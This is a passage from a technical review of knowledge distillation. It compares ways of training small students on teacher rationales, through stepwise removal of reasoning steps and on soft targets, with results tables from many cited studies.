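| Before the answer, then gradually removed | A shrinking rationale, then 7 | 7 |

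Putting the rationale before the answer slows every answer the student gives. The other placements add computation only during training, but they don't let the student use the rationale to work out its answer. The rationale then helps only if learning to predict it improves the weights that produce the answer.

### Training on the rationale as a separate task

Hsieh and colleagues used a separate task in Distilling Step-by-Step. They showed PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, about ten questions with worked solutions, then had it write a rationale and an answer for every training question. The students were T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. Each training question became two exercises, with a prefix to mark whether the student should produce the answer or the rationale. The total loss was

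loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss.

The label loss measures how badly the student predicts the answers, the rationale loss measures how badly it predicts the rationales, and λ weights the rationale loss. After training, the student gets only the prefix for answers.

They trained the 220-million-parameter student on growing shares of four datasets. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a student trained with rationales on 12.5% of the data beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. Students with rationales also beat full-data fine-tuning with 75% less data on ANLI, a harder dataset of the same kind, 25% less on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and 20% less on the arithmetic problems in SVAMP. These students trained on human labels. When PaLM's answers replaced the labels, which is closer to distilling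 an amplified system, 12.5% of the questions was again enough in the best case.

The gains in accuracy on the full datasets were more modest. The table gives the same student's accuracy in percent.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale and answer in one output | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Rationale and answer as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

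On e-SNLI, the rationales reduced the number of examples needed by seven-eighths but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on the full dataset. When more data barely improves accuracy, a small gain can replace many examples. The 6-point gain on ANLI is better evidence that the rationales contained information the answers didn't.

The same rationales helped much less when the student had to write the rationale and then the answer as one output. On ANLI and CommonsenseQA, a student trained this way did slightly worse than one trained without rationales. The quality of the rationales also mattered. When a 20-billion-parameter model wrote them instead of PaLM, the student kept most of its gain on ANLI but almost none on SVAMP.

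### Keeping a long rationale from crowding out the answer

Separate tasks also let the trainer control how much the answer counts. Ordinary language-model training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so a one-token answer with a 25-token rationale gets about 4% of the weight. If the trainer averages the two losses separately and then adds them, the answer gets half.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, found that this choice decided whether rationales helped at all. They trained Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks such as classifying a text's topic or the writer's stance. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had these average scores over five tasks:

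| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 73.4 |
| Rationale before the answer, written out in use | 61.3 |
| Rationale after the answer | 68.1 |
| Separate tasks, one average over all tokens | 70.5 |
| Separate tasks, two averages added together | 77.0 |

Only the separately averaged losses beat training on final answers alone. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on final answers alone gave an average score of 88.5, while training it to write the rationale first gave 80.0. Shi and colleagues point out that these tasks mostly require finding the key part of a text, which a model can do without a chain of steps. They observed that small models analysed the whole text in their rationales and made mistakes in doing so.

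### Before the answer or after it

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two placements directly, using the same rationales for both. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, each training question with its correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained three small students, with the rationale before the answer, after it, or not at all. They repeated both placements with the words of each rationale in random order. These are the students' accuracies on CommonsenseQA in percent, where guessing would score 20%:

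| Training | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale before the answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Rationale after the answer | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Scrambled rationale before the answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Scrambled rationale after the answer | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Putting the rationale after the answer gave the best results, and leaving it out gave the worst, for all three student models on all three datasets. Two of the datasets were OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and QuaRel, which asks about everyday physics.

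A language model writes from left to right, so its answer can depend only on text that comes earlier. With the rationale after the answer, the model learns

P(answer, rationale | question) = P(answer | question) × P(rationale | question, answer).

A direct-answer student needs only the first factor, and the trainer can stop the student as soon as it has answered. When the rationale comes first, the answer depends on the rationale the student writes, and a small student may write a bad one. Scrambling the rationales did so much damage in that position because the student learned to write a jumble of words and then had to answer from it.

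Placing the rationale first can cause another problem if the teacher wrote it knowing the correct answer. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes how a student trained this way learns to predict a diagnosis from an explanation that already points to the right one, but in use has to write that explanation without knowing the diagnosis. Its predictions got worse with this format and recovered when the same text came after the diagnosis. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about films. Training on 900 examples with the rationale first lowered the model's performance, partly because it became biased towards the last option. Its performance improved strongly when one or two sentences of rationale came after the answer.

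An amplified system finds its subanswers before its final answer, so a rationale that follows its transcript shouldn't contain reasons invented to justify that answer. But if the trainer asks a model to write up the transcript neatly, the model will see the final answer and may justify it with steps the system never took.

### What the student gets from the words

The scrambling result is strong evidence that these students did not improve by learning to reason. They wrote nothing before answering, and scrambled text with no readable argument helped them almost as much as the original text.

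Further tests showed that the useful words were the ones that connected a particular question to its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues cut the rationales, which averaged about 36 tokens, to the 15 tokens that most influenced the answer in a model trained to reason before answering. When they placed these after the answer, GPT-2 scored 71.3% on CommonsenseQA, slightly more than with full rationales, and scrambling the 15 tokens made no difference. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, the tokens kept include "strength", "throw" and "faster". Words that people picked out as important also helped, though less. On QuaRel, GPT-2 scored 67.1% with these, 71.3% with the automatically chosen tokens and 59.1% with no rationale. Adding 15 words close in meaning to the answer barely helped.

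Extra computation didn't fully explain the gains either. GPT-2 improved somewhat when it had to produce meaningless tokens before its answer, but the benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens and never matched that of a real rationale. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) controlled for length with the text after the answer. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether a prompt was safe, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points, while adding a sentence of the same length with no content didn't raise it at all. Tuning the learning rate might provide some of that gain with less effort. In a closely matched model, it was enough to close a gap of 2 to 3 points between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

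Learning to predict the connecting words probably makes the network represent the relevant concepts while it is still reading the question. Wadhwa and colleagues found some support for this by estimating GPT-2's answer from its intermediate layers. On questions that all the students got right, the model trained with rationales after the answer usually gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32, compared with layer 39 for rationales before the answer and layer 44 for none. They say they haven't fully explained the effect.

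These results may not carry over to an amplified system's rationales. A commonsense rationale mostly names a missing fact, and "bodybuilders", "strength" and "faster" suggest the same fact in any order. In the rationale for s^13(1), most of the meaning depends on the order. If the words were scrambled, the student could still learn that 4 and 3 matter, but not which of them is six steps from 1. The models were also small, with at most 2 billion parameters in the students and 7 billion in the teacher. The baseline may also have been weak, because most training settings were left at their defaults. Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B gained most from rationales on OpenBookQA, where they did worse than the older GPT-2 when trained on answers alone.

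The difference in tasks could also explain why a rationale after the answer helped these students but hurt those of Shi and colleagues. A commonsense rationale adds knowledge that isn't in the question, whereas a text's topic can be found in the text itself. The weight on the answer may also have differed.

### Asking a student that learned to reason for a direct answer

A trainer could also put the rationale first during training, then ask the student to skip it in use. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) gives some reason to think this could work. It describes agents that learned to write out their reasoning before choosing an action. As training went on, the actions they chose without reasoning also became more accurate, at about the same rate as the actions they chose with it, and the two matched more often.

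*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), though, reports that small models trained on an artificial task learned to generalise in fewer training steps when a larger share of their examples included reasoning, but the gap between their accuracy with and without reasoning grew. A medical model in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) also became more dependent on its reasoning after distillation. The average probability it gave to its eventual answer before writing anything fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

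These findings are compatible, because direct answers can improve even as reasoned answers improve more. Skipping the rationale is easy to try, but a student that was never trained to answer directly will probably lose some accuracy. Removing the rationales gradually provides that training.

### Removing the rationale a few words at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, call their version stepwise internalization. They start with a student that writes all its steps, then keep training it while gradually deleting tokens from the start of the rationale. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, the student first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. The digits of each number are reversed to make the steps easier to predict, so the full training text is "8 4 + 0 6 3" followed by "8 0 4". They delete the first 8, then the 4, and so on until only the answer,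 "8 0 4", remains.

If the rationale has tokens z₁ to zₘ and the first s have gone, the student minimises

−log P(answer, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | question).

Deng and colleagues removed 8 tokens of working per pass through the training data. Nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens of working, so removing them all takes about 31 passes. Because each deletion changes the target abruptly, they reset the optimiser's running statistics every time. They also deleted a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, to give the student early practice at the next stage.

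They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, using 808,000 training problems for each length. The table shows how often the model got the whole product right.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps, still written in use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

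For nine-digit numbers, the student without written steps was about 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them. The faster student has only 12 layers, far fewer than the number of steps in the written calculation, but many of those steps can run in parallel. The number of written steps therefore doesn't show whether a calculation fits in one pass.

The results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, were less impressive.

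| Training | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13% | 17% | 28% | 38% |
| Steps, gradually removed | 30% | 35% | 31% | 51% |
| Steps, still written in use | 41% | 44% | 74% | 68% |

Gradual removal helped every student, but Phi-3 gained only 3 points and lost most of the gain from written reasoning. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, a 70-billion-parameter student scored 7% after training on about 7,500 answers. Mistral, also trained on answers alone, reached 38% with a training set about 50 times as large, which suggests that the earlier student failed at least partly because it had too few examples. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and almost half of the earlier student's training answers were wrong.

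Removing the rationale gradually during training takes many passes. At 8 tokens per pass, a 2,000-token rationale would take 250 passes, and removing 16 tokens per pass instead stopped the student from learning seven-digit multiplication. Training can also fail for no visible reason. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed completely.

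Deleting from the end of the rationale worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that the student can spread the work of the early steps over its reading of the whole question, whereas the last steps depend on earlier ones and leave it very little text over which to compute them. For s^13(1), deleting from the beginning would mean removing "Thirteen is twice six plus one" first and "one more leads to 7" last.

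They also tried a tree-shaped rationale, which splits the multiplication into one-digit multiplications and adds the results in pairs. Of their formats, this is the closest to an amplified system's transcript. It reached 95% on nine-digit numbers and failed on 11-digit ones, much like the ordinary format, so the tree shape made little difference.

When the student can't learn to answer without writing any of the rationale, the trainer can stop removing steps before they are all gone. GPT-2 Small never learned to multiply 11-digit numbers without written steps, but with only some of the steps removed, it was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as when it wrote the full rationale.

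### Why multiplication is hard to learn from answers

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the internal workings of a student trained by gradual removal and compared it with one trained on answers alone. Both had two layers, started from random weights and trained on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. The student trained by gradual removal got every test problem right, while the one trained on answers alone got about 1% right, although 81% of its digits were correct. A 12-layer version trained on answers alone did no better.

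Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, as aᵢ and bⱼ. For column k of the product, add up every aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, then add the carry from the previous column. Call this the running sum, ĉₖ. Its last digit is the digit of the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34:

- ĉ₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8
- ĉ₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1
- ĉ₂ = 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4

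The answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, column 3 has four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. The student trained on answers quickly learned the two rightmost digits, which depend on few products, and the leftmost, which is easy to estimate. It later learned the third from the right, but never the four in the middle. All of its remaining error then came from those four digits, and more training didn't reduce it.

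The successful student's first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each column. Bai and colleagues could read the running sums from its internal state with a linear formula, but the same method was much less accurate on the answers-only student. The two networks were the same size, so the answers-only student had enough capacity to multiply this way, but its training did not find the solution.

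They then fixed the problem without any written steps. They attached a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that gather information from other positions) in the second layer, and trained it to output ĉₖ as the network wrote each digit. The total loss was

loss = answer loss + λ × (average squared error in the running sums).

With this auxiliary loss, the same two-layer network reached 99%. The predictors aren't needed after training, so the student answers directly. An amplified system's subanswers could in principle serve the same purpose as the running sums, but it's hard to know which subanswer to attach where. Bai and colleagues made that choice after working out how a successful network solved the problem. They describe their fix as specific to multiplication.

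A related approach has the model take a few hidden steps before it answers, passing forward internal states instead of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each hidden step and reports more stable training than when only the answer is supervised. The hidden steps add some computation when the model is used, but less than a written rationale would.

Transformers can learn multiplication from answers alone under other conditions. With ten times as many problems and a model that had already trained on ordinary text, the answers-only baseline of Deng and colleagues reached 29% on four-digit numbers. They also list a 2-billion-parameter model that scored 95% without written steps, and earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned multiplication with up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. The shorter problems have much the same role as subquestions added to the training set. *On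 the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the format of the problem. Writing the digits in a line puts related products far apart. On a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. A trainer could therefore check whether easier questions or a better layout solve the problem before adding rationales.

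### Long reasoning traces

Current reasoning models write much longer rationales, called reasoning traces, in which they try ideas, check them and backtrack. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from Qwen3.5-397B, which ran to thousands of tokens on hard questions. They had two other models each shorten every trace to around a tenth of its length. The table gives the overall accuracy, in percent, of students trained with LoRA. For shortened traces, it shows the better of the two versions.

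| Student | Answers only | Shortened traces | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 39.0 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59.0 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 78.1 | 83.0 | 86.2 |

This is not a fair test of whether rationales help a student that answers directly, because the students trained on traces also wrote traces in use. Their gains therefore combine what they learned in training with the benefit of writing out their reasoning before answering. The full traces also gave them about 25 times as much text to train on. When Griot and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, some answers-only students failed. The smallest scored 0.1% because it almost never stopped writing before it reached the length limit. Griot and colleagues suggest that the models may need a different training setup to answer directly.

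The smallest student in these experiments did slightly better with full traces than with shortened ones, despite its limited capacity to imitate long traces, but it gained less from them than the larger students did. Full traces did the clearest harm when a student ran out of tokens. The 8-billion-parameter student hit the 8,192-token limit on up to 15% of questions, mostly in long calculations, and in mathematics it scored only 45.8% with full traces, against 58.1% with shortened ones. Simply cutting the full traces off at the length of the shortened ones gave the smaller students clearly worse results than the shortened traces did.

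In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison with answer-only training, using questions that require combining several facts from supplied passages. They trained students on the MuSiQue benchmark and tested them on both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some students learned from final answers, some from their own unedited traces that had led to correct answers, and some from edited traces. The figures are the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

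| Student | MuSiQue: answers only | MuSiQue: own traces | MuSiQue: edited traces | 2Wiki: answers only | 2Wiki: own traces | 2Wiki: edited traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 40.5 | 58.0 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 42.6 | 58.4 | 47.9 | 52.1 | 68.6 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 51.4 | 31.1 | 55.9 | 36.8 | 54.6 | 62.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 57.8 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 72.3 |

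On the benchmark they trained on, all four students did much better when trained on final answers than on their own traces. This fits the earlier point that a student learns little from its own outputs, whereas the verified answers included questions it had got wrong. On the other benchmark, the students did better when trained on their own traces, and three of the four scored lower after training on final answers than before any training. A trainer who tests only on questions like those in training would miss this.

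Editing the traces gave better results on both benchmarks. A larger model revised the student's correct attempts and repaired its wrong ones, using the verified answer as a guide. The training target was the version that made a frozen copy of the student most confident in the right answer. When the larger model wrote a fresh rationale instead of editing the student's attempt, Qwen3-8B's score on 2Wiki fell from 68.6% to 48.3%.

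The weight on the answer mattered here too. Li and colleagues got their best result on 2Wiki with a small extra weight on the answer tokens. When they kept the edited traces in the text but trained the student only to predict the answers, its score on MuSiQue was almost unchanged, at 57.3%, but its score on 2Wiki dropped to 41.7%. The student had to learn to produce the reasoning, not just read it, for the benefit to carry over to 2Wiki.

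Other experiments with long traces seem to conflict with the scrambling result. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter student tolerated wrong numbers and even wrong final answers in its training traces, but did much worse when steps were deleted, inserted or shuffled. That student writes its reasoning before it answers, so it needs to learn how one step follows another. When the rationale comes after the answer, the student never has to use it, and word order can matter much less. The content of long traces can matter too. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) tested this by replacing each intermediate conclusion with a string of blanks of the same length. The extra length alone didn't account for the gain, so the conclusions themselves probably helped.

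A trainer with an amplified system could adapt the editing method by having the student attempt each question and a larger model correct the attempt using the recorded subanswers. The system's final answer, which may be wrong, would replace the verified one. Li and colleagues tested edited traces only on students that reason before answering, so it is uncertain how much a student that answers directly would gain from the same text placed after the answer or in a separate task.

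## Soft targets and what a full distribution adds

Subanswers and rationales add text to the training data, whereas a soft target adds only probabilities for the possible answers. A single teacher model choosing from a fixed list computes these probabilities before it picks an answer, so recording them takes no extra work. An amplified system does need extra work to produce them, so it matters how much they improve the student model.

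### Temperature and the distillation loss

A neural network that chooses among answers first gives each one a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Networks normally use T = 1, and higher values flatten the distribution. Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, show that dividing the scores by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A trainer who has only the teacher's probabilities can therefore still change the temperature. This is what happens to the invented soft target for s^13(1):

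| Answer | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Each of the other five | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Hinton and colleagues flattened the teacher's and the student's distributions by the same amount during training, then returned the student to T = 1 for use. When they knew the correct labels, they trained on a weighted average of two losses:

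loss = (1 − λ) × hard loss + λ × T² × soft loss

The hard loss is −log of the probability that the student gives the correct answer at T = 1. The soft loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's flattened distributions, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* reports that a much lower weight on the hard loss usually gave the best results. A small student can't match the soft targets exactly, and the paper found that it helps if the student's errors lean towards the correct answer. For an amplified system working on questions without known answers, the hard loss would have to use the system's own final answer.

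The factor T² keeps the balance steady when the trainer changes the temperature. The soft loss pushes the student's score zᵢ with a gradient of (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where pᵢ is the teacher's flattened probability. Raising T weakens this push through the division by T, and also because flattening brings qᵢ and pᵢ closer together. If vᵢ is the teacher's score and N the number of possible answers, the gradient at high temperatures is approximately

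(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²),

provided each set of scores averages zero. Without the correction, going from T = 10 to T = 20 would make the soft loss about four times weaker relative to the hard loss.

At high temperatures, the same formula's gradient approaches that of the squared difference ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², up to a constant, so the student learns to match the teacher's scores. Every answer counts equally, including those to which the teacher gives almost no probability. Those very low scores may contain useful information, but they may also be noisy, since the teacher's own training hardly constrained them. In tests on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two layers. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures of 2.5 to 4 worked best, which suggests that a very small student does better when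 training ignores the lowest scores.

### Dark knowledge

"Dark knowledge" is the usual name for the information in the probabilities of wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2, these probabilities might be reversed. The hard label is "2" for both images, although one looks more like a 3 and the other more like a 7.

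At T = 1, a student would learn almost nothing from this, because such tiny probabilities barely affect the loss. If the remaining seven digits also have a one-in-a-billion chance each, then at T = 5 the target for the first image becomes 84% for 2, 5.3% for 3 and 1.3% for each other digit, so the resemblance to a 3 noticeably affects training.

In one of the two experiments from 2015 that are still the best-known demonstrations, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data used to train the student. The student made 206 errors on 10,000 test digits, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. Most of these errors occurred because the constant that the network adds to its score for "3" was far too low, as the student had never seen a 3. Raising this constant by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s. The student then recognised 98.6% of the 3s, although it had learned what they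 look like only from how much other digits resembled them. Hinton and colleagues chose the correction using the test set, so this figure is somewhat inflated.

In the other experiment, a student with 85 million parameters assigned each short slice of a speech recording to one of 14,000 sound categories. Trained on hard labels from all the data, it classified 58.9% of test slices correctly. With hard labels from only 3% of the data, about 20 million examples, it reached 44.5% before it began to overfit. With soft targets on the same 3%, it reached 57.0% and didn't overfit. However, the teacher had trained on the full dataset, so only the student needed less data.

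### Similarity between answers or simply softer targets

Researchers have offered three explanations for results like these. The one closest to the original idea is that soft targets show the student which answers resemble each other. The experiment without 3s strongly supports this, since the student had no other source of information about that digit. But similarity can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and Zhu (2023) point out in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* that distillation also works with only two possible answers, where the one wrong answer has no other wrong answers to resemble.

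Soft targets may also help by regularising the student, which keeps it from becoming overconfident and fitting its training data too closely. Label smoothing does this without a teacher by mixing each hard label with a small uniform probability for every answer. At T = 1, the distillation loss has the same form, with the teacher's distribution in place of the uniform one. This explanation fits the image experiment of Mason-Williams and colleagues, in which uniform targets raised accuracy.

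Zheng and Yang found that students trained on soft targets were less confident than ordinary students at T = 1, as expected if regularisation were the main effect, but more confident at T = 4. Training at T = 4 flattens the student's distribution only for the comparison with the teacher's, so the distribution the student uses afterwards can still be sharply peaked. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language model learned from a copy of itself that could see the reference response. Where this teacher had low confidence, distillation raised the reference token's probability to 0.86, compared with 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning. Label smoothing can also hold confidence down, but it spreads the remaining probability the same way in every context, whereas a teacher's alternatives can vary with the context.

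### Less noise in the training signal

The third explanation treats the hard label as a random draw. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and A is right 70% of the time for questions that look like this one. The student gives A a probability of 0.6. A hard label pushes the student's score for A up by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the label is A, and down by 0.6 if it is B. The average push is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1, which is in the right direction, but 30% of the labels push the wrong way. It takes about 21 labels for the noise in their average to become as small as the average push. A soft target of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B gives a push of exactly 0.1 every time.

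Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that, for any fixed student, the loss computed from the true probabilities has the same average as the loss computed from hard labels, and its variance is never higher. The variances are equal if every question has only one possible label, because then there is no randomness to remove. *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) contains a matching result for gradients.

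A real teacher only estimates the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues therefore bounded how far the student's training loss can be from its true loss on new questions:

mean squared gap ≤ V/N + C × (average error in the teacher's probabilities)²

Here V is the variance of the soft-target loss across questions, N is the number of questions and C is a constant. Adding questions shrinks the first term but not the second. This fits Lanzillotta and colleagues' finding that soft targets help most when the student has little data.

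The bound also implies that a teacher's accuracy matters less than the quality of its probabilities. Menon and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem by distorting a perfect teacher's probabilities without changing which answer was most probable. The teachers remained equally accurate, but the students did best with the undistorted probabilities. They also trained image-recognition teachers with 8 to 56 layers. Accuracy kept rising with depth, but the probabilities were best at 14 layers, and that teacher produced the best student. Deeper networks tend to be overconfident, and a higher temperature can partly correct this. When a 32-layer network taught a 14-layer one, a temperature of 2 gave the most accurate teacher probabilities and a temperature of 3 gave the most accurate student.

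*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) extended the analysis to stochastic gradient descent. For ordinary training, the standard bound on the distance from the best weights has one term that shrinks with every step and another that doesn't, because random labels keep changing the student's weights even after it has found the best ones. With the exact probabilities, the second term disappears, because a student that matches the target on every question has no error left to correct. The proof assumes that the student can represent the true probabilities and that the loss has a convenient shape, but real networks may not satisfy these assumptions.

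Random errors in the teacher's probabilities bring back some of the noise. It follows from the formulas of Morad and colleagues that soft targets are less noisy than hard labels whenever the variance of those errors is smaller than every true probability, so errors on rare answers matter most. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) also shows that how much the noise falls depends on the teacher and on a well-chosen weight for the soft loss.

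Morad and colleagues then used Bayesian teachers, which average their predictions over many plausible sets of weights and usually give better probabilities. On CIFAR-100, these produced more accurate students than ordinary teachers in all 12 pairings of teacher and student. The largest gain was 4.3 points, from a teacher only 0.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one. When they converted ordinary trained teachers into approximately Bayesian ones, the teachers became slightly less accurate, but 11 of the 12 students improved. Similarity and regularisation could also contribute to these gains, but only the variance explanation predicted that a less accurate teacher with better probabilities could produce a better student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, a review by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), treats the explanations as complementary.

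Applying this to an amplified system requires deciding what the "true" probabilities are. The question s^13(1) has one right answer, 7, so if the goal is accuracy, the true probability of 7 is 1. A teacher's 0.90 then reflects its own unreliability, and a correct hard label would be a better target. If the goal is to copy the system, or if nobody knows the right answer, the alternative to the soft target is one of the system's own answers, which is wrong one time in ten, so the soft target does remove noise.

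### How many samples each kind of target needs

Zhao and Zhu worked out how much a distribution can reduce the number of samples needed in the worst case. Their student is a lookup table with a separate entry for each of S possible inputs, so learning about one input doesn't help it with another. There are A possible answers, and the student sees n randomly drawn inputs, each with an answer sampled from the teacher. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, averaged over inputs. The last column gives the sample sizes for 1,000 inputs, 100 answers and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

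| What the student gets with each input | Error | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled answer | √(SA/n) | 10 million |
| A sampled answer and its probability | SA/n | 1 million |
| The full distribution | S/n | 10,000 |

With sampled answers alone, the student has to estimate every probability by counting, and the error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. If each sampled answer comes with its probability, one appearance gives that probability exactly, and the remaining error comes from answers that haven't yet been sampled. With full distributions, one example of an input gives the probabilities of all its possible answers. The only errors are then on inputs that haven't appeared in training, and the number of possible answers no longer affects the error.

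The middle case arises when a model's interface returns an answer together with its probability, as an early version of GPT-3's did. The obvious loss for this case multiplies the usual hard loss by the teacher's probability for the sampled answer:

−Σᵢ p(aᵢ | xᵢ) log q(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Weighting each sampled answer by the teacher's probability counts that probability twice, because likely answers already appear more often in the sample. Even with unlimited data, the student converges to the square of the teacher's distribution, rescaled to sum to 1. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the student gives them 0.94 and 0.06. Zhao and Zhu show that minimising the squared difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities works instead, because it is zero only when the student gives each sampled answer the teacher's probability.

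Hard labels do much better than the worst case when the teacher is almost certain. Let ξ be twice the largest probability that the teacher leaves for answers other than its favourite, over all inputs. The error from hard labels is then at most about

√(ξSA/n) + S/n.

If the teacher assigns a probability of at least 0.999 to its most likely answer on every input, ξ is 0.002, and the student in the example needs roughly 40,000 samples instead of 10 million. If that probability is always 1, the first term is zero and hard labels are as good as full distributions. Soft targets therefore save the fewest samples on questions with one clear answer, such as arithmetic that the system reliably gets right, and can save far more on questions where the system divides its probability among several answers.

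The digit experiments look like a counterexample. The teacher was nearly always right and very confident, but soft targets at T = 20 reduced a smaller network's errors from 146 to 74. One reason is that the smaller network had no other regularisation, so almost any softening might have helped. The other is that real students generalise from one input to another, unlike Zhao and Zhu's lookup table. Tiny probabilities hardly affect Zhao and Zhu's measure of error, but after flattening they can still help a network learn which features matter. Real networks can also do worse than the table, because they often fail to match the teacher even on their training examples.

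Someone who needs only the teacher's most common answer doesn't need to estimate the distribution. If the system gives 7 on nine runs out of ten, a majority vote over a few runs will almost always return 7. The million-sample figures apply when the student's own probabilities also have to be right.

### When the answer is text

A language model produces a distribution for each token that depends on the question and all the tokens before it. In many current models, this distribution covers a vocabulary of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, storing one full set of scores takes about 304,000 bytes, so a 25-token rationale takes 7.6 megabytes. *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) puts the storage needed for a small instruction dataset at about 112 gigabytes, which its method compresses to 200 megabytes without losing performance.

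The usual shortcut is to keep the teacher's k most probable tokens, rescale the teacher's and the student's probabilities for those tokens so that each set sums to 1, and compare the two. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, list studies that use k between 10 and 128. They prove that the resulting loss doesn't depend on the total probability the student gives to the other tokens, which they call the tail.

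Their example has a vocabulary of 12 tokens, of which the trainer keeps four. The teacher gives these four 80% of its probability, in the proportions 50, 25, 15 and 10. One student matches the teacher exactly. Another keeps the same proportions but gives the four tokens only 40% in total, so its tail is three times as large as the teacher's. After rescaling, both students have a loss of zero. Over the full vocabulary, the second student's KL divergence from the teacher is 0.335.

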